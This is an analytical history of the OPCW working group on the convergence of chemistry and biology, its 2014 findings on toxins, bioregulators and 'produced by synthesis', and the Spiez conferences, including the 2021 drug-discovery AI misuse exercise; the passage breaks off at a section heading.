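# The OPCW working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology as a precedent for reviewing AI-enabled science

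## What was the convergence group, and how did it work?

The Temporary Working Group on the Convergence of Chemistry and Biology was a panel of scientists that advised the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons. The OPCW's Director-General asked the group what the growing overlap of the two sciences meant for the ban. Companies had begun to make ordinary industrial chemicals with yeast and enzymes, and chemists had learned to build molecules, including genes, that only living things used to produce. The group met four times between November 2011 and November 2013, and its final report appeared in June 2014. It has drawn new interest as a precedent because in 2025 the OPCW used the same kind of panel to review artificial intelligence.

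### Two treaties and the ground between them

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons but has no verification regime, so no inspectors check whether its members comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It does have inspectors, who belong to the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff. *Temporary working groups of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*, by Hotchkiss and Clapham, puts the number of states that have joined the CWC at 193.

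The CWC's ban can apply to any toxic chemical, whether or not the treaty lists it. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can, through its chemical action on life processes, cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. Every such chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and keeps to types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Forman (2014), in *Impact of Science and Technology on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reminded an audience of diplomats that nitrogen mustard, for example, is both a listed warfare agent and, in the form of a salt, a cancer drug.

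The treaty's three Schedules list the chemicals, and some families of chemicals, to which specific declaration and inspection rules apply. Such lists go out of date quickly. Forman, then the OPCW's science policy adviser, said more than 110 million compounds and genetic sequences had been added to the chemical registry since 1993. A new poison is illegal as a weapon from the day someone first makes it, even if no Schedule names it and inspectors have no routine reason to look for it. Convergence left the ban intact but made compliance harder to check.

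Some substances fall under both treaties. Toxins are poisons made by living organisms, and the only two in the Schedules are ricin, from castor beans, and saxitoxin, from certain marine algae. Bioregulators are chemicals the body makes to control functions such as blood pressure, breathing, sleep and mood. At the group's first meeting, Robin Black, of the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, explained a chart that ran from "poison" to "infect", with the classical chemical agents at one end, bacteria and viruses at the other, and bioregulators and toxins in the middle. The chart dated from the mid-1980s, and the members agreed that it needed updating, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Seventeenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011). Australia's working paper for BWC experts, *The Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2012), cited a warning that this middle ground might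 widen as researchers discovered more such molecules and found ways to make them in quantity.

### The route of advice

The CWC is one of the few arms control treaties that oblige their members to keep up with science. Article VIII, paragraph 21(h), requires the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all member states, to "review scientific and technological developments that could affect the operation of this Convention". The same paragraph calls for a Scientific Advisory Board (SAB). France first suggested such a board in 1987, arguing that new science could undermine verification. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, the idea survived the negotiations partly because the wording stayed vague about who would control the board. Signatory states then could not agree on the board's terms of reference for more than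 four years, and adopted them only in December 1997, after the treaty had entered into force.

The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) sets out the rules that applied to the convergence group. The Director-General appoints the board's 25 experts from member states' nominees. They serve as individuals, not as delegates, for three-year terms, with no more than two in a row. When a question needs more depth than the board can provide, the Director-General may create a temporary working group to study one issue by a deadline. A board member chairs the group, outside experts can join, and it deliberates in private. The board reviews the group's report and may comment on it, but must attach it unchanged to its own report. The board reaches its own conclusions by consensus. If consensus fails, its report must reflect the minority view.

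From there the advice goes to the Director-General, who decides which recommendations to act on and passes them to the member states. No one is required to follow them. For the convergence group, the last step came in September 2014, when the Director-General sent a response to the Executive Council, the 41 states that oversee the OPCW's daily business.

This arrangement gives the Director-General strong control over the process, since one official picks the experts, frames the question and decides what to do with the answer. In return, the scientists do not have to negotiate their findings with governments and, as Forman stressed, they make their recommendations independently of the Secretariat. How well the arrangement works depends on the question. The convergence group received a broad one, which the Director-General widened between the first and second meetings.

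The BWC had no comparable body, so the CWC's was the only treaty body equipped to study a problem that fell under both treaties. The BWC came closest with a draft protocol that included an optional board, but talks on the protocol collapsed in 2001. From 2012 its members discussed science as a standing item at their yearly meetings. IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a summary from the global network of science academies, records that a roundtable in April 2016 was still debating why the treaty needed a scientific advisory process at all.

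### How the group came about

The group's final report, the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), begins with the late 1980s, when negotiators in Geneva considering chemical production thought mainly of the processes that had yielded nerve and blister agents, although industry already made many chemicals biologically. States must declare certain plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals "by synthesis". In 1992 the delegations could not agree whether this included plants that used fermentation or enzymes, so they left the phrase undefined. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who later briefed the group on this history, called it a "creative ambiguity".

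The phrase caused few problems for some years. The SAB looked into it in 1999 and found that industry made few chemicals biologically in declarable amounts. By 2011, companies had announced biological plants well above the declaration threshold, and some states were declaring such plants while others were not.

The wider question came up in April 2007 at a workshop in Zagreb, which the OPCW held with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry to prepare for the treaty's second five-yearly review. *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Balali-Mood, Steyn et al., 2008) reported the workshop's findings. Mahdi Balali-Mood, a toxicologist from Mashhad, later joined the convergence group. In February 2008 the Director-General discussed convergence in a note to the review conference. He wrote that it clearly affected the scientific basis of the treaty,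 but that how to adapt the treaty's implementation was less clear. He reaffirmed the general purpose criterion, pointed to a mismatch between the plants the inspection rules were designed for and the facilities where chemistry and biology were now converging, and called for more study "at the practical level".

Discussions about the BWC also prompted the group's creation. In the autumn of 2010 the American and Chinese academies of science hosted a workshop in Beijing on trends relevant to the BWC. Participants singled out the faster pace of change, the spread of knowledge through the internet, and the blurring of boundaries between disciplines. The Director-General asked the SAB what these trends implied for the CWC. In April 2011 the board answered that the new methods could be misused, but that it needed expertise from the biotechnology industry to complete an assessment. It recommended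 a temporary working group, and the Director-General approved the first terms of reference the following month.

The convergence group was not quite the first temporary working group, although Hotchkiss and Clapham describe it that way. A group on sampling and analysis held its sixth meeting in the same week of November 2011 that the convergence group first met.

### Mandate, members and meetings

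Under its terms of reference, the group was to examine how biological processes make chemicals, how far industry relied on them, and whether they could be used to make toxic chemicals, toxins or bioregulators. It was also to examine the chemical synthesis of biological agents and even of replicating organisms. The group was to advise on the meaning of "produced by synthesis", look for other disciplines merging with chemistry, consider whether anyone could identify early-warning signs of "game-changing events", and suggest how experts on the two treaties might work together. In June 2012, after comments from the Director-General, a revised version added the benefits of convergence, such as better protective equipment and medical treatment. The mandate ran for two years from the first meeting.

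The OPCW's final report lists 14 members, including one who joined for the fourth meeting but could not attend. Ten sat on the SAB for at least part of the period. Four worked for defence or military research institutes, in Australia, Britain, China and Russia, and others came from universities in Algeria, Argentina, Britain and Iran. Piers Millett, from the small United Nations unit that supports the BWC, linked the group directly to that treaty. Mathews chaired the first meeting. The chair has to be a member of the SAB, and Mathews's term on the board ended that month, so William Kane, a consultant to the chemical company Monsanto, took over. Mathews stayed on as an ordinary member.

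The board had asked for biotechnology expertise, but the group's members had rather little of it. Of the four members from outside the SAB, only William Provine of DuPont came from a company that made chemicals biologically on a large scale. Guest speakers filled part of the gap. Joel Cherry, head of research at the Californian firm Amyris, described how engineered yeast had gone from laboratory to factory, and Richard Johnson of the consultancy Global Helix covered trends in the global industry. Scott Mohr of Boston University spoke on synthetic biology and bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. Pieter van Boheemen came from the Dutch community of do-it-yourself biologists, who work outside professional laboratories.

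The four meetings, in November 2011, September 2012, April 2013 and November 2013, lasted nine days in all. European Union money helped pay for the working groups' meetings, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Nineteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2012). Members did much of the work between meetings. The OPCW's *Report of the Third Meeting of the SAB Temporary Working Group* (2013) shows that a member would typically present a topic, the others would discuss it, and someone would take on an assignment. Black took biosensors, Mohr took informatics, and Hua Li, of the Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences, followed the research on ricin. Members also agreed to send in striking new papers for a shared online portal.

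The group reviewed evidence gathered by others, in varying depth. At the first meeting, members recommended a survey of the biotechnology industry and a detailed feasibility study of toxin production. The final report instead included two less thorough pieces of work. It gave the results of a survey of synthetic biology products that a Washington think tank had already published, and it reviewed the literature on ricin as an example of a protein toxin.

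The group held closed sessions, but the OPCW published a report of each meeting and circulated the third and fourth reports to member states before the SAB had reviewed them. At the last meeting, the members accepted a draft of the final report and formed a committee to finish it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Meeting of the SAB Temporary Working Group* (2013). The SAB adopted the finished report, with its 19 recommendations, on 27 June 2014.

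### The test of what is realistic

Mathews, the chair, told the first meeting that many published articles on convergence discussed what might happen in theory, but that there was little information on what was "realistically possible" with the science of the day. The group took on the task of judging what was realistically possible. The Australian paper to the BWC experts repeated Mathews's point in almost the same words.

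For each kind of substance, the members asked whether a biological route offered any advantage over the existing chemical synthesis or natural source. They also asked whether anyone could run it outside a laboratory, at what cost and with what skills. After the first meeting, the SAB asked the group to concentrate on production beyond laboratory scale. Kane told the members that in industry this involves process development, scale-up, capital, start-up and a working demonstration, which together normally take years.

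The approach is useful largely because its answers can turn out to be wrong. No evidence could disprove a warning that engineered microbes "could" one day make a given poison. The judgement that it is simpler to extract the poison from its natural source can be checked, because it depends on present costs and methods and may stop being true when those change. The members attached that caveat to their view of toxins. The test also helps an organisation with few inspectors decide what deserves attention now.

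The standard's weakness is that it was based on current capability. At the April 2013 meeting, Millett described CRISPR, a gene-editing method, based on papers published in the previous two months. Its proponents thought it might become a major tool, and it did. But a method only a few months old carried little weight under the standard, and in the final report CRISPR appears in a footnote, among several examples of enabling technologies, and in the glossary. Amyris is a more awkward case because it is evidence both for and against the standard. Three postdoctoral researchers founded the company in 2003, and ten years later it was making chemicals on an industrial scale. That is slow enough to reassure an inspector, but it is only two of the CWC's review cycles, and a panel applying the same test in 2003 would have had good reason to set the company's plans aside.

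Comparison with existing routes also cannot cover substances that nobody has made yet, because they have no existing route. In *On the Convergence of Chemistry and Biology*, a talk to BWC experts, group member Stefan Mogl (2013) reported that biological methods might offer advantages for new types of toxic chemicals, but that the group had not studied any specific examples. The members also acknowledged that industrial scale matters little for the most potent toxins, because a small amount is enough.

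The mandate asked the group for early-warning signs. Under that heading, the final report discusses nanotechnology and lists other converging disciplines, but it names no event or measurement that should trigger a new assessment. Instead, the members recommended that the OPCW consider reviving the group periodically, for example every five years, ahead of the SAB's regular report on science and technology.

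## What did the group find, and were its judgements sound?

In 2014 the group judged that convergence had changed the chemical industry considerably but the threat from chemical weapons only slightly. It based this view on separate assessments of classical warfare agents, toxins, bioregulators, and viruses and bacteria, which appear in the OPCW's final report. For each category, the members applied their test of what was realistic, judged the current threat, and described what would require a reassessment.

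### Classical agents and toxins

The members found the classical agents, mainly nerve and blister agents, the easiest to assess. They knew of no advantage in making these agents biologically, and thought it would be harder than making them by ordinary chemistry. Laboratory research had made a biological route conceivable, but they found no industrial use of it. Since biotechnology might make such routes more practical, they asked the SAB to track which chemicals companies were making biologically, and to review progress in enzyme design before the next review conference. Their assessment seems to have held for some time, since the Director-General was still writing of the "potential" of engineered cells to make toxic chemicals or their precursors in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023).

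Toxins were a harder case, because living things already make them. The members took engineered production seriously because researchers had modified yeast to make high yields of artemisinic acid, which is used to produce a malaria drug. They thought it "at least conceivable" that a microbe could similarly make a toxin in significant quantities. But they found natural sources simpler than engineering for ricin and for the small amounts of saxitoxin that laboratories legitimately need. Chemists could also synthesise many toxins from scratch, but the members thought scale and complexity limited this method in practice, and they rated the threat of its misuse as low.

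A low rating of this kind means only that the new technology adds little to the danger. The poison itself can still be dangerous. The members noted that incidents of misuse had raised concern about ricin, and their judgement about synthesis did not make another such incident less likely.

The comparison also depends on having a good existing route to start from. The members thought that natural sources of saxitoxin met the legitimate demand, such as the small amounts laboratories need for test kits, but would not suit a weapons programme. For weapons, then, there was no good existing route to compare with, and the group had to rely on the general difficulty of synthesis, which is a weaker argument and will go out of date sooner. The members also remarked that people had voiced similar concerns in the early days of genetic engineering. That is true, but it is a weak reason to expect the same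 outcome again.

### Viruses and the skills to make them

Viruses and bacteria fall mainly under the BWC, but the mandate included them. Scientists had synthesised the poliovirus in 2002 and several other viruses since, and the members accepted that laboratories could now make a broad range of viruses. They thought a wholly synthetic bacterium would probably be made eventually. But they concluded that obtaining an existing organism was usually simpler than building one.

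In the group's view, the threat was held down by the scarcity of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the laboratory bench and cannot easily write down. The technology was becoming more accessible, but the "intangible skills" remained in relatively few facilities.

The finding about the skill needed to build a virus has the least support of the group's main findings. The members cited no study of who had the skills or how long a newcomer took to acquire them. Elsewhere in their report, they wrote that treating biology as a branch of engineering, with standard interchangeable parts, allowed people with less skill and experience to do more in less time. Their example was the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which teams made up mostly of undergraduates produce modified organisms over a summer. In 2013 it drew more than 250 teams, with 2,500 members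 from around 30 countries. The two passages do not contradict each other, because the students' work fell far short of building a virus. The 2012 winners, for instance, had made a bacterial sensor for spoiled meat. But much of the group's reassurance about viruses depended on the skill barrier, and the members had some evidence that skill barriers in biology were falling and no measure of how fast.

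By 2023 the SAB had become much more worried. Its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), prepared for the fifth review conference, said that technical barriers to designing and synthesising dangerous bacteria, viral genomes, toxins and bioregulators "are falling quickly" because of lower costs and wider access. The board also thought that student competitions and amateur biology groups had made professional knowledge and skills easy to find. The Director-General repeated the point about falling barriers in his response.

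The group was probably not wrong in what it claimed. Its members described the position in 2014, and their caveat about toxins allowed for roughly the change that the SAB later reported. It is harder to say how far the revision goes. The SAB covered bacteria, viruses, toxins and bioregulators in a single sentence, which did not compare synthesis with the older routes. A barrier can fall quickly and still be high, so that sentence does not show whether any particular verdict from 2014 has reversed.

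### Benefits for defence

The members found the most promising benefits in enzymes. Researchers had altered a bacterial enzyme so that it broke down one nerve agent 15,000 times more effectively than the natural form. Enzyme-based decontaminants were gentler than the chemicals then in use and less harmful to the environment. Other researchers were developing proteins that could neutralise a nerve agent in the body, either as a treatment or as protection before exposure. More than twenty experimental sensors used biological components to detect nerve agents or related pesticides, or to diagnose exposure to them.

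To its credit, the group judged the possible benefits by the same practical standard as the risks. No regulator had yet approved any of the protein drugs for human use, and one leading candidate needed a large dose because each molecule of the protein could neutralise only one molecule of the agent. Two enzyme products for decontamination were still prototypes. For gas mask filters, the members thought ordinary carbon was hard to improve on, since it works well and costs little. They warned that it takes a long time to get promising equipment from the laboratory into the field.

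### The dispute over bioregulators

The group openly disagreed with outside commentators about bioregulators. Jonathan Tucker, an American arms control specialist whose 2010 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the group cited, had warned of new incapacitating agents, chemicals meant to disable people rather than kill them. Malcolm Dando and Michael Crowley of the University of Bradford had also warned of them. Bioregulators were obvious candidates because they already control sleep, mood and behaviour. Most of the concern was about peptides, short chains of amino acids that make up the largest class of bioregulators.

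The members rated the threat as low and replied that some commentators may have overstated it. Natural peptides have inherent disadvantages as weapons, because the body breaks them down rapidly, most pass poorly through the lungs or into the brain, and they are expensive to make. The members knew of no published data suggesting that any individual peptide acting on the brain should count as a chemical of concern. Convergence had not provided an easier biological method of making peptides either, because drug companies still found chemical synthesis the cheapest way to make many small ones.

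Some of this reasoning is solid, particularly on the drawbacks of natural peptides. The point about published data is weaker, because a government that had found such a chemical would probably not publish it. The members also acknowledged that nobody seemed to know how well peptides would withstand use in a weapon, and that drug companies were working to overcome the same drawbacks, which also limit peptides as medicines. They answered that any improvement would add cost and complexity. These would deter a manufacturer more than a state with a military purpose. The members noted that some bioregulators other than peptides were highly active, and in some cases highly toxic, but they gave no separate judgement on these. Their recommendation was more cautious than their rating, since they asked the Technical Secretariat to build its own knowledge of bioregulators and of new methods of drug delivery.

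The two sides were also partly discussing different things. The group considered whether peptides would make good incapacitating agents, while the commentators were worried about incapacitating agents of any kind, including synthetic drugs that act on the central nervous system and do not depend on convergence. The SAB has sided with the commentators on this wider concern. In the OPCW's 2023 report, the board recalled its assessment that some of these chemicals are as lethal as nerve agents. It added that their use in law enforcement had caused deaths and permanent harm, that nobody can control the dose once such a chemical is in the air, and that no known example has an adequate margin of safety. It also took a position much closer to Tucker's than to the group's, warning that convergence was increasing the risk of a novel toxin or bioregulator that would get past existing defences.

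The problem was harder because the CWC lists law enforcement as a permitted purpose. A familiar example is tear gas, which irritates the senses and wears off soon after exposure ends. A government might argue that a drug that makes people unconscious serves the same purpose. The SAB rejected the comparison with tear gas, but told the 2018 review conference that the technical discussion was exhausted and the issue was now one of policy. In December 2021 the Conference of the States Parties decided that using aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

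Police can therefore no longer claim that exemption for such an aerosol. But the SAB pointed out that "aerosolised" refers to small solid particles or liquid droplets in a gas, and does not cover gases or vapours. The Conference would have to revise the wording to include every airborne form. The Conference added no chemicals to the Schedules, so its decision brought no new routine declarations or inspections. Instead, it asked the SAB to keep the science under review, and the board has since recommended a temporary working group on the subject.

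The decision also does not settle who was right about peptides. Whether it covers a chemical depends on where the chemical acts and how someone releases it, not on whether the body also makes it. It would cover a peptide that acted on the brain but not one that acted elsewhere in the body. The general purpose criterion applies to either peptide if anyone intends it as a weapon.

### Enabling technologies and the 10% forecast

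The members attributed the pace of change to a few enabling technologies: DNA sequencing and synthesis, informatics, computing capacity, technical data on the internet, and robotics in research laboratories. They called these critical, but treated them as ways to make other work quicker and cheaper, and reached no separate judgement on any of them. This was a gap in the method, because progress in these technologies might overturn the group's judgement on toxins. By 2023 the SAB was treating artificial intelligence and automated laboratories as subjects in their own right.

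The group was more specific about industry, reporting that biological processes would account for about 10% of chemical production volume by 2020. It had good reasons to expect growth, including volatile oil prices, a push for cleaner processes, and better tools for modifying microbes. Industry already used biological processes to make several bulk chemicals, such as lactic acid, on a scale of more than 50,000 tonnes a year. The group also drew on a survey of synthetic biology products, which listed 68 products from companies in 10 countries. Chemicals were the largest category, with 25 products.

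The 10% figure rests on a single article in a trade magazine, *ICIS Chemical Business*, published in April 2012 under the headline "Biomass chemicals to be competitive in 10-15 years". The headline implies a date between 2022 and 2027, which fits oddly with a tenth of world output by 2020. The members did not explain how the share was calculated or whether it included fuel ethanol, which could change it considerably. Two later OPCW documents are relevant to the forecast but do not test it. A 2017 survey of member states counted production plants rather than tonnes, and in 2023 the SAB called microbial production "increasingly attractive" but gave no percentage. It seems best to treat the figure as a trade estimate that pointed in a plausible direction.

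The group's judgements about weapons do not depend on it. The growth of biological production mattered more to the inspectors, who needed to know whether their rules applied to the new facilities.

### What counts as "produced by synthesis"

According to the OPCW's *Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2016), a state must declare any site that "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for any single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. "Discrete organic chemical" covers nearly every carbon compound with an identifiable name and structure, including the alcohol in beer.

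A large brewery therefore has to file a declaration only if fermentation counts as synthesis, a question the negotiators left open in 1992. In December 1997 the member states decided at the Conference that "production" of scheduled chemicals included biological processes. They did not decide this for unscheduled chemicals, and referred the question to the SAB in November 1998. The rules clearly covered biological production of scheduled agents, in which the group later saw no advantage, but it was unclear whether they covered the ordinary chemicals that industry was actually making biologically.

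The group concluded that the phrase should cover "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance". The SAB endorsed this in September 2012, almost two years before the final report appeared. The interpretation is hard to fault scientifically, because a company ends up with the same chemical whichever way it makes it, and the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical already disregards the method of production. Read literally, though, it would bring in thousands of breweries, distilleries and vinegar makers. The members recognised this and said there might be scientific grounds for a detailed set of exemptions, for example for plants that make alcoholic drinks or biofuels, but they did not draw up the list. They also asked the Secretariat to study whether anyone could convert a bio-based plant to make chemicals of concern. Without an answer to that, it is difficult to judge which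 plants are worth inspecting.

Progress after that was slow. In April 2014 the OPCW's *Issues Under Regular Consultation and Outstanding Issues* (2014) still listed the phrase among the matters the Executive Council had not resolved, under a mandate dating from 1997. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Twenty-First Session* (2014), the Director-General agreed with the group's report but put off any policy proposals until another temporary working group, on verification, had finished. The SAB later reconsidered the question and gave the same answer. In November 2016 the Secretariat asked the member states how many more plants they would have to declare if they adopted the broad reading.

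The OPCW's *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017) covers replies from only 32 states, one of them in Africa. Their practices differed so much that identical production plants in two countries could have different obligations under the same treaty. Twelve states already declared plants regardless of the process used, although four of these made exceptions, such as for alcoholic drinks. Of the seventeen that did not, some took synthesis to mean only traditional chemistry, while others had national rules that exempted fermentation, or food and animal feed. One state counted peptides, but not proteins, as discrete organic chemicals.

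The figures strongly support exemptions. Without exemptions, the states that supplied numbers would have to declare about 3,150 more sites, of which 2,904 make food and drink and 182 make biofuels. Excluding these leaves an increase of about 60. The larger total is probably too low, since nine states could not give a precise number and some did not count brewers, bakeries or dairies. Still, it is clear enough that food, drink and biofuels account for most of the increase, and the Secretariat concluded that with such exclusions the impact would be small.

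The group's broad reading was workable, provided that states agreed on the exemptions. The survey was less helpful on whether the extra 60 or so plants matter to the treaty. The Secretariat considers multipurpose batch plants more relevant, because operators can more easily convert them to make other chemicals. But many states could not say which of their plants were of this type. Exempting plants by product also has a drawback, because what a plant makes today is an imperfect guide to what else it could make.

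In September 2017, the Secretariat offered the results as a basis for further consultations among the member states. It still described the scope of "production by synthesis" as an outstanding issue, nearly 19 years after the Conference had sent the question to the SAB. The group had answered the scientific part of the question in about ten months, counting from its first meeting to the SAB's endorsement.

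## What happened after 2014, and how did the Spiez conferences reach AI?

Several of the group's 19 recommendations were about how the OPCW should keep getting advice. The members wanted a forum like theirs to continue, either as another temporary working group or as a standing arrangement under the SAB, and suggested reviving the group about every five years. They wanted regular contact with BWC experts. They also proposed that the Director-General ask states to consider knowledge of biology when nominating people to the SAB. In the OPCW's September 2014 response, the Director-General agreed with the whole report and attached a table of planned actions.

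### What became of the institutional advice

Contact with the BWC fared best, partly because it was already under way. The Secretariat had been holding side events at BWC meetings since 2012, and Kane presented the group's report to BWC experts in August 2014, a month before the Director-General replied. The Director-General also intended to invite the chair of the BWC meetings to The Hague. Two years later, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Twenty-Fourth Session* (2016), the Secretariat was planning another side event at the BWC's review conference that November, and the SAB had put science advice for the BWC on its agenda. The group had asked for "a structured approach", but side events are only loosely structured, since they depend on someone organising them and on delegates choosing to come.

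It is harder to tell what happened about biological expertise. The Director-General wrote that he had already appointed SAB members who knew the biological sciences and would encourage states to nominate more, but he gave no number or target. He could not have done much more, because he can choose only from the people states nominate. At the 2016 session, visitors supplied some of the biological expertise. Jean Armengaud of the French atomic energy commission explained new ways of identifying toxins and pathogens, and Mirko Himmel of Hamburg University described a public web tool for monitoring compliance with the BWC. The convergence group had also relied on guest speakers, who can easily fill a gap in expertise but do not stay to write the advice.

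The OPCW departed furthest from the members' intentions over the standing venue. The Director-General wrote that a new working group "could potentially be established in 2016-17" to cover the first 11 recommendations, which dealt with the science. He also noted that scientific developments had been a standing item at SAB sessions since 2012. That practice predated the recommendation for a standing venue, so it can hardly count as a response.

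By October 2016 the OPCW had more pressing work. Its fact-finding mission was looking into alleged chemical attacks in Syria, and the SAB advised the Director-General to consider a working group on forensic and other investigative methods. The SAB's published agenda for a 2017 session has an item on forming that group but none on forming a new one for convergence. Later groups worked on the analysis of biological toxins and then, in 2025, AI. The OPCW does not appear to have reconvened the convergence group.

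The choice is easy to defend, because inspectors in Syria needed better methods at once and the convergence group had itself rated most of the threats it studied as low. Money also mattered. The Director-General named cost among the factors that limited how often the SAB met, and Britain and Australia were helping to pay for the working groups that year through voluntary contributions. But the low ratings were conditional on someone checking them again, and the group's members had named toxins, enzyme design and synthetic organisms as subjects to review before the 2018 review conference.

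After the working group's mandate ended, the SAB continued to review convergence in its own reports for the review conferences, and Switzerland did so less formally through a series of workshops. In October 2016 the SAB thanked the Swiss government for the workshops, which it said offered "a mechanism for continuing review" of convergence. It planned to draw on the first two workshop reports in its advice to the 2018 review conference. The group's members had recommended a standing arrangement under the SAB, but the one that followed was run by a single member state.

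### A conference in Spiez

The series is called Spiez CONVERGENCE, after the Swiss town where it meets. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, organises it with the Center for Security Studies at the technical university ETH Zurich. The Swiss foreign and defence ministries support it.

Stefan Mogl is the clearest link between the Spiez conferences and the convergence group. He worked at Spiez Laboratory, was a member of the group throughout, and chaired the SAB for part of that time. Its members re-elected him unanimously in June 2013, according to the OPCW report of that session. He and three others wrote the organisers' account of the series, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022). Before the series began, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry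 held a workshop in Spiez in February 2012. In the convergence group's view, the workshop had underlined the need to look at the merging sciences.

The Spiez organisers scan the scientific literature and follow arms control specialists' concerns to choose subjects that might affect the CWC or the BWC. They invite researchers, people from companies of all sizes, and officials who work on the two treaties. Attendance is by invitation only, but the reports are public. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* carries five, each 41 to 48 pages long, for the conferences of 2014, 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2022. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened the 2022 conference in person.

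Spiez Laboratory (2024) announced a sixth conference for 8–11 September 2024. The conferences usually take place every two years, which would put a seventh in autumn 2026, but the laboratory's page for the series, dated March 2026, lists no date for one.

### From biology to computing

The first conference, in October 2014, stayed close to the convergence group's subject. Its two themes were "Chemistry Making Biology – Biology Making Chemistry" and enabling technologies.

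The programme had broadened by September 2016. Christophe Curty described nine blocks of sessions to the SAB. They still began with ways of making chemicals, but went on to 3D printing, genome editing, the large-scale measurement of genes and proteins, the storage of data in DNA, and tiny structures built by folding DNA. One block centred on CRISPR, which the group's final report had barely mentioned. An American intelligence assessment had listed genome editing as a concern that February, which gave the organisers a topical reason to include it.

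Some of the 2016 discussion reopened questions that the group had treated as more settled. Speakers described plants that make very potent drug ingredients under safety standards close to those of high-containment biological laboratories. In many respects these plants resemble the facilities that the CWC controls most strictly, but the declaration system is based on tonnage, and they produce too little to have to declare it. The group's work on "produced by synthesis" had not dealt with this gap. The group had also counted better protection as a benefit of convergence, but when the SAB discussed the conference, someone raised the concern that an army that can protect its own troops may find chemical weapons more usable.

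Computing entered the discussions gradually. The conferences before 2021 discussed the new biological databases, but according to Brackmann and colleagues, researchers could not yet combine the data well enough to learn much from them. The SAB also discussed computing at the same session in October 2016, when one of its members, Ponnadurai Ramasami, gave a talk on computational chemistry as a way to study chemical warfare agents. According to the OPCW record of the discussion, which doesn't mention possible misuse, the board called computational chemistry a useful research tool and named uses such as medical treatments, decontaminants and catalysts.

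By 2022 the organisers were writing that digital methods and AI had matured enough to influence a wide range of sciences. They thought the main change was that ideas could now move more easily from a computer into the physical world, as when companies began work on COVID-19 vaccines from a published genetic sequence. Descriptions of the series have broadened accordingly. Spiez Laboratory described the 2024 conference as covering scientific and technological developments that might affect arms control, without mentioning chemistry or biology. Its *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026) refers to the convergence of "various disciplines" and includes export controls alongside the two treaties.

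After the subject changed, Brackmann and colleagues still compared a new method with existing routes, as the convergence group had done. They considered whether someone might misuse the ability to rebuild a virus from its sequence, and concluded that this matters only once rebuilding the virus is easier than obtaining the natural one. They added an exception for anyone who wants an altered virus, a case that the group's test could not handle.

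### The drug-discovery case of 2021

In 2020 the conference organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery firm in North Carolina with no background in arms control, to speak about how AI in its field might be misused. Its researchers had never seriously considered the question. While preparing the talk, they tested whether their own software could be misused, and it returned thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. They presented the result at the September 2021 conference, and the talk made the series widely known.

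They made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could, so the finding concerned only software predictions that nobody had tested in a laboratory. Two of the company's scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, then described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They left out the details of how it was done and called it a wake-up call for their colleagues. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the team then briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the OPCW's AI group later took up the case.

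Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist and former head of the OPCW's laboratory, replied in the same journal under the title "No chemical killer AI (yet)". According to Brackmann and colleagues, he argued that predicting a molecule is not the same as producing it, and that anyone set on making a chemical weapon would find it easier to use a known agent than to work out how to make a new one. Brackmann and colleagues added that the law would not change, since any of these molecules would be a chemical weapon if someone used it as one.

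Margaret Kosal, who studies technology and security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the same point independently in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024). She allowed that such tools might help a highly motivated actor, such as a sophisticated state programme, design toxic compounds on a computer, but making the compounds and handling them safely would still take expertise and materials. She thought this was difficult enough with known chemicals and harder with new ones, because nobody has studied how those behave.

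The company's researchers and their co-authors answered Blum within weeks in a one-page reply, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). The title fits what they had said from the start, that the exercise was meant to teach people in their field to think about misuse. On that reading, the two sides disagreed little. Blum was right that the company had shown little, and the researchers could fairly say that they had spent their careers on such software without asking what else it could do, and that most of their competitors were probably no different.

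Blum's reply applies the convergence group's old test to a new technology, and it has the same strengths and weakness. It answers the fear that AI gives an ordinary poisoner something they could not get before, but it is less convincing where a government wants a new agent for its own sake. It also depends on production staying hard, and the "yet" in Blum's title rightly allows for that to change. The evidence on this has changed since 2022, though mostly for biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems now match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and they can lower the expertise someone needs by tailoring advice to a particular task. According to the report, it is still very uncertain how much this adds to the real risk. Producing a weapon still takes materials that software cannot supply, and studies of how much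 the software helps are difficult to run.

### A concern that shrank

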